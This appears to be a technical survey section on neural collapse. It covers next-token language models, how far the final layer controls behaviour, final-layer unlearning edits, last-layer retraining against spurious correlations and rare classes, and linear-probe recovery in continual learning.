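A language model is also a classifier, and its classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary. It computes a feature vector for the context, which is the sequence of tokens so far, and its final layer computes a logit for each possible next token. A token's class mean is the average feature vector of all contexts that the token follows.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, made the first systematic measurement of neural collapse in this setting. They trained 230 small language models, with 3.4 to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by larger models. Next-token prediction breaks all the usual conditions for collapse:

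- The vocabulary had 29,233 tokens, but the models had at most 1,024 features.
- Token frequencies were very uneven. The average token appeared about 16,000 times, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.
- The same context can have different continuations. Over half of the sequences began with "Once upon a time", and only about three quarters of those continued with a comma.
- Language models usually train for only a few passes through the data and never come close to zero error.

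The third condition changes the solution that training approaches. Suppose a comma follows a certain context 75% of the time and the word "there" follows it otherwise. The context has the same features in both cases, so the two classes share a point in feature space. The model can do no better than give the comma a probability of 0.75, which means its logit leads that of "there" by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The average loss for this context cannot fall below 0.56, and longer training would not widen the lead further. In an image classifier with clean labels, the lead can keep growing.

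Wu and Papyan found some movement towards collapse in larger models and with more training. The contexts of each token formed tighter groups, and the class means spread more evenly over a sphere. The average cosine between means fell to about 0.001, but the cosines varied more from pair to pair, which suggests that some tokens stayed close together. The learned final layer and the nearest-class-mean rule also agreed more often. However, the weight rows did not come to align with the class means as the models grew.

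Stronger weight decay strengthened most of these properties, as it does in image models. In a separate test with 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, agreement between the two rules accounted for about half of the variation in validation loss. Alignment accounted for about a third, so it may matter among otherwise equal models even though it doesn't improve with model size. All of these models were small and trained for one pass over the data.

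The optimiser could also hinder alignment. Language models are commonly trained with AdamW, which Zhao and colleagues found prevents close alignment even on balanced image classes. Súkeník and colleagues' theorem about transformers assumes equally large classes, so it doesn't apply when classes are unbalanced.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) looks for a geometry that suits language better, starting from a matrix that records which tokens follow which contexts in the training data. In its theory, the singular vectors of this matrix determine both the weight rows and the context features. These vectors correspond to concepts that related words share. Thrampoulidis and colleagues' geometry for unbalanced classes is a special case of this one.

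If two tokens follow exactly the same contexts, their rows in that matrix are identical, and so are their weight rows, much like those of merged rare classes. If one of two near-synonyms were removed from the output, the model would mostly predict the other in its place. Two papers also treat full collapse as the wrong description of language models. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) concerns a semantic geometry that appears only temporarily during next-token training, and *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) concerns lower limits on the information in a language model's features.

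An owner can stop a language model from producing a token by setting its logit to minus infinity, however far the model's features have collapsed. Replacing the final layer with class means is much riskier in a language model than in an image classifier, because the final layer and the nearest-class-mean rule were far from full agreement in Wu and Papyan's models.

### Which results need collapse?

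The results about final-layer edits in the first three rows of the table hold for any classifier with a linear final layer. The other results require some part of neural collapse.

| Result | What it requires | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A large enough bias cut gives zero forget accuracy and cannot lower retain accuracy | Nothing about the geometry | – |
| A final-layer edit leaves a probe's score unchanged | The earlier layers stay frozen | – |
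| The old final layer restores the forgotten class | The earlier layers stay frozen | – |
| Forgotten pictures have no preferred retained class | Tight classes and equal wrong logits | Test pictures, similar classes on a softmax code |
| Reversing the forgotten row leaves retained classes correct | At least three evenly spread classes | Opposite classes on a softmax code |
| Projecting out the forgotten row spares the other classes | Evenly spread means and aligned weights | Merged rare classes, opposite classes |
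| Class means can replace the learned final layer | Each picture is closest to its own class mean | Classes with unequal spread, language models |
| Weight rows reveal the class means | Alignment | Rare classes, AdamW, language models |

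## How much of a model's behaviour does the final layer control?

Lowering a bias or reversing a weight row stops a network from predicting a class, but changing the final layer can do much more. How much the layer controls depends on whether we mean the answers a new final layer could produce or where the network holds the information behind those answers. Under full collapse, both can be determined exactly. A new final layer can assign any answer to any class, but the layer holds almost none of the information that distinguishes the classes.

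### Any table of logits

In a fully collapsed network, all training pictures of class $j$ have the same features and therefore the same logits. A $K \times K$ table $L$ therefore describes the network's behaviour on its training data, where $L_{kj}$ is the logit of class $k$ on pictures of class $j$. For any such table, there is a final layer that produces it.

To prove this, let the rows of $M$ be the centred class means, and suppose the global mean is zero. (If it isn't, subtracting $W\mu_G$ from the biases at the end corrects for it.) With $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones, the final layer has to satisfy

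$$W M^\top + b\,\mathbf{1}^\top = L.$$

The centred means sum to zero, so $M^\top \mathbf{1} = 0$. Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf{1}$ gives $Kb = L\mathbf{1}$, which makes each bias the average of its row of $L$. This leaves

$$W M^\top = L - b\,\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

and every row on the right now sums to zero. The class means have only one linear relation among them, so $M$ has rank $K-1$, and the rows of $M^\top$ span all the vectors of $K$ numbers that sum to zero. A suitable $W$ therefore exists for any $L$. If the means form a simplex ETF with vectors of length 1, the weight rows are

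$$w_k = \frac{K-1}{K}\sum_j L_{kj}\,\mu_j.$$

In the four-class example, suppose we want to swap the labels of classes 1 and 2, merge class 4 into class 3, and never use label 4. One table that does this is

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The formulas give $w_1 = \tfrac34\mu_2$, $w_2 = \tfrac34\mu_1$, $w_3 = \tfrac34(\mu_3+\mu_4)$ and $w_4 = 0$, with biases $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and 0. For a picture of class 4, the third logit is $\tfrac34(-\tfrac13+1)+\tfrac12 = 1$ and the other three are 0, as intended. Multiplying all the weights and biases by 10 raises the probability of the chosen label above 0.999.

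The table can also hold the logarithms of any probabilities above zero, so a new final layer could give each class the average probabilities that a retrained network gives it.

The proof works for unevenly spaced means too, as long as the $K$ means have no second linear relation among them. If the means of two rare classes have merged, their columns in $L$ must be equal. If the means of four classes form a square, with 1 opposite 3 and 2 opposite 4, then $\mu_1 + \mu_3 = \mu_2 + \mu_4$, and every row of $L$ must satisfy $L_{k1} + L_{k3} = L_{k2} + L_{k4}$. No final layer can then give one label to classes 1 and 3 and another to classes 2 and 4. The first label's logit would have to be higher than the second's on classes 1 and 3 and lower on classes 2 and 4, but each label's logits have the same sum over both pairs.

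### Where the information lies

With ten classes, the table has 100 entries, while a final layer on 512 features has 5,130 weights and biases. The remaining 5,030 degrees of freedom don't affect the model's outputs on fully collapsed training pictures, but they do affect its outputs on new pictures, whose features scatter in other directions.

The final layer itself contributes even less. Anyone who has the ten clusters of features, but not their class labels, can compute the class means and rebuild the layer except for its scale and the order of its rows. There are about 3.6 million ways to assign ten labels to ten clusters, so picking the right one takes about 22 bits of information.

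Everything else comes from the earlier layers, which is why the probe in *Forgotten but Recognizable* failed almost completely on a randomly initialised network.

### Forgetting a single picture

Full collapse also limits what final-layer edits can do. If every training picture of a class has the same features, any final layer gives them all the same logits. Editing that layer can make the model forget all the training pictures of cats or none of them, but not just one.

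In real networks some scatter remains, which loosens the limit at a price. Take two pictures $x$ and $x'$ of class $y$, and suppose we want to move $x$ to class $j$ and keep $x'$ in $y$, each with a lead of at least 1. Adding the two conditions gives

$$(w_y - w_j)\cdot\big(h(x') - h(x)\big) \ge 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lVert w_y - w_j\rVert \ge \frac{2}{\lVert h(x') - h(x)\rVert}.$$

If the class means have length 1 and the two pictures are 0.01 apart, the difference between the weight rows must be at least 200 long, compared with 1.63 in the original tetrahedron. Weight decay penalises such long rows.

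The number of directions in which a class's pictures scatter also affects how easily a flat boundary can separate one picture from the rest. Suppose a class has 5,000 pictures, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in all 512 directions. A typical picture is about $\sqrt{512}\,\sigma$, or $22.6\sigma$, from the class mean. Measured along the line from the mean to that picture, nearly all the others lie within $4\sigma$ of the mean, so one flat boundary can cut it off from them. If the pictures scatter in only nine directions, a typical picture is about $3\sigma$ from the mean, and we should expect about seven others to lie farther out along that line.

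Even where it is possible, cutting a picture off is usually the wrong goal, because a retrained network would probably still call the picture a cat. Proper unlearning would leave the picture's features where an unseen cat's would be, and that requires a change to the earlier layers. A class-mean classifier makes the point exactly. Removing one picture from a class of $n$ shifts the class mean by

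$$\frac{\mu - h(x)}{n-1},$$

which is zero under full collapse. The final layer is the same with or without the picture, so any influence the picture had is in the earlier layers.

Scatter helps more when the pictures to be forgotten have something in common. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its features collapsed. Within each of the five clusters, the two original classes still formed separate groups, which were visible even after 1,000 epochs. The researchers found these groups without using the original labels and trained a linear classifier on them that reached over 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set. A new final layer could therefore forget the dogs and keep the airplanes, even though the network was trained with one label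 for both.

In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell removed data from retained data after unlearning. They worked with vertical federated learning, where several parties each compute features from their own part of every picture and send them to a party that holds the labels. Probe accuracy exceeded 96% on several datasets when the removed data was a whole class, but was about 50%, the same as guessing, when it was a random 5% or 10% of the pictures. The low score is weak evidence of forgetting. Pictures chosen at random don't form a group as a class does, so a linear probe may be unable to tell them from the rest even if the network memorised every one.

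### Retraining the final layer against shortcuts

Outside unlearning, researchers usually change the final layer to restore an ability. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that rely on shortcuts. In one dataset, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land, so a network can do well in training by using the background, but it then does badly on waterbirds in front of land.

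Their method keeps the earlier layers unchanged and replaces the final layer with a new one, trained on a small set in which all combinations of label and shortcut are equally common. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing combination.

| Task | Worst group, original | Worst group, new final layer | Average, original | Average, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
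| Landbird or waterbird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour in faces | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Group DRO trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, and it requires a group label for every training example. It scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the worst groups in the four tasks. The new final layer did about as well on three of them.

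One network trained only on birds in front of their usual background had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, so its features already contained the information needed to recognise the birds. Pretraining may explain much of this, because the network started from ImageNet weights.

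They also trained smaller networks from scratch, on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. With a new final layer, the networks could still classify the bottom half well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less well if it showed a car or a truck, which are harder to tell apart.

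Retraining only the final layer failed more clearly to correct texture bias. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. On pictures where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new final layer on pictures with their normal texture removed raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. The new final layer therefore achieved about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network.

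Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Average accuracy fell by almost three points.

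Le and colleagues found that some individual features responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but switched to the patch when one was present. The final layer can't undo this switch, because the feature no longer carries the lesion's signal. If the feature instead added the two signals, the final layer could subtract the patch by using another feature that responds only to patches. This evidence comes from heatmaps of a few example features, and the researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

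*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* later examined why retraining the final layer works. A new final layer helped only when its data was more evenly balanced across groups than the original training data. The experiments didn't support the paper's initial hypothesis, which was that neural collapse biases the original final layer towards the common groups and that fresh, uncollapsed data corrects this. With better-balanced data, the retrained layer's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained with the same balance. For these shortcuts, at least, most of the harm from unbalanced data therefore seems to happen in the final layer.

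### Relearning the final layer for rare classes

In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2019), Kang, Xie and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about rare classes. They used a version of ImageNet in which the largest of the 1,000 classes had 1,280 pictures and the smallest had five. After ordinary training, they retrained different parts of the network, drawing pictures from every class equally often.

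| Part relearned | Over 100 pictures | 20 to 100 pictures | Under 20 pictures | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| Final layer | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |
| Final layer and last block | 61.4% | 45.8% | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Whole network | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |

Changing more of the network made the result worse. Part of the problem with the original layer was that common classes had longer weight rows, as the theory of unbalanced collapse predicts. Dividing each row by a power of its length, without retraining, brought overall accuracy to 49.4%. A nearest-class-mean rule reached 47.3%.

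Accuracy on the rarest classes was still less than half that on the common ones. The rare classes' features may be worse, or a handful of images may be too few to set a class's final-layer weights well. Kang and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations.

Relearning the final layer remains useful alongside newer training methods. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) first trained the features with a loss that corrects for class frequency, then relearned the final layer, which still improved accuracy on rare classes.

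### Old tasks in continual learning

Continual learning trains one network on a series of tasks. Accuracy on the earlier tasks often collapses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If each task has its own final layer, this happens because later training changes the features but not the old final layer. That is nearly the reverse of a final-layer edit, which changes the final layer and leaves the features as they were.

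In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes. A ResNet-18 scored 82.2% on the first task after learning it and 20.8% after learning the other nine. A linear probe on the final features still scored 64.8%, so a new final layer could restore all but 17 of the 61 points lost.

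Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, looked at smaller pieces of information than whole classes. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express features as a long list of mostly inactive units that tend to respond to one visual pattern each. After training on a new task, many units from the old task stopped responding. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the new features back to the old ones, and many of the units came back. A final layer can absorb such a map, because

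$$W(Th + t) + b = (WT)h + (Wt + b),$$

so a new final layer can make use of anything that the map restores. Recovery was incomplete, however, and it generally weakened as the network learned more tasks.

In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) use "shallow forgetting" for lost accuracy that a linear probe can recover and "deep forgetting" for a loss of separability in the features. They studied replay, which stores some old pictures and mixes them into later training. A small store prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting disappeared only when the store held nearly all the old data.

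They trace the gap to neural collapse. The features of the few stored pictures of an old class cluster tightly, so they determine how $W$ acts in only a few directions. The rest of $W$, like the 5,030 free numbers in the ten-class example, can vary without changing the loss on those pictures. Other pictures of the class spread out in the remaining directions, and the final layer's boundary may leave some of them on the wrong side even though a better boundary exists.

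Without replay, the old classes' features themselves shrink. The theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues treats an old class like one that the network has never seen. Its mean soon loses its component in the directions that the current classes use, and late in training the remainder shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. With their CIFAR-100 settings, a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and weight decay of $\lambda = 0.0001$, the remainder would halve about every 69,000 steps, or roughly 890 passes through a ten-class task. Weight decay also limits the growth of the current classes' features, which helps keep the old classes separable, so its overall effect can be helpful or harmful.

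The most striking recovery is also hard to interpret. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to 0%. A new final layer raised it to 41.5%. Probe accuracy fell from 61.6% to 46.8% in the last block of layers but barely changed in the earlier blocks. The researchers conclude that the network kept most of its knowledge but lost access to it.

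But a probe on the first block had scored 64.5% right after the first task, almost ten points more than the network's own accuracy. General image features can evidently support a good probe score without the rest of the network. Trivedi and Melwani don't report how well a new final layer would do on the first task if the network had trained only on the other nine, so some of the 41.5% may not come from remembering the first task.

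In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023), Hess, Verwimp and colleagues correct for this by comparing the accuracy lost with the accuracy gained from training on the task. Suppose a probe scores 50% before the network trains on a task, 60% just after, and 51% once it has learned several others. The drop is only nine points, but that is 90% of the ten points gained. They found that, measured this way, forgetting in the features tends to be just as catastrophic as forgetting at the output.
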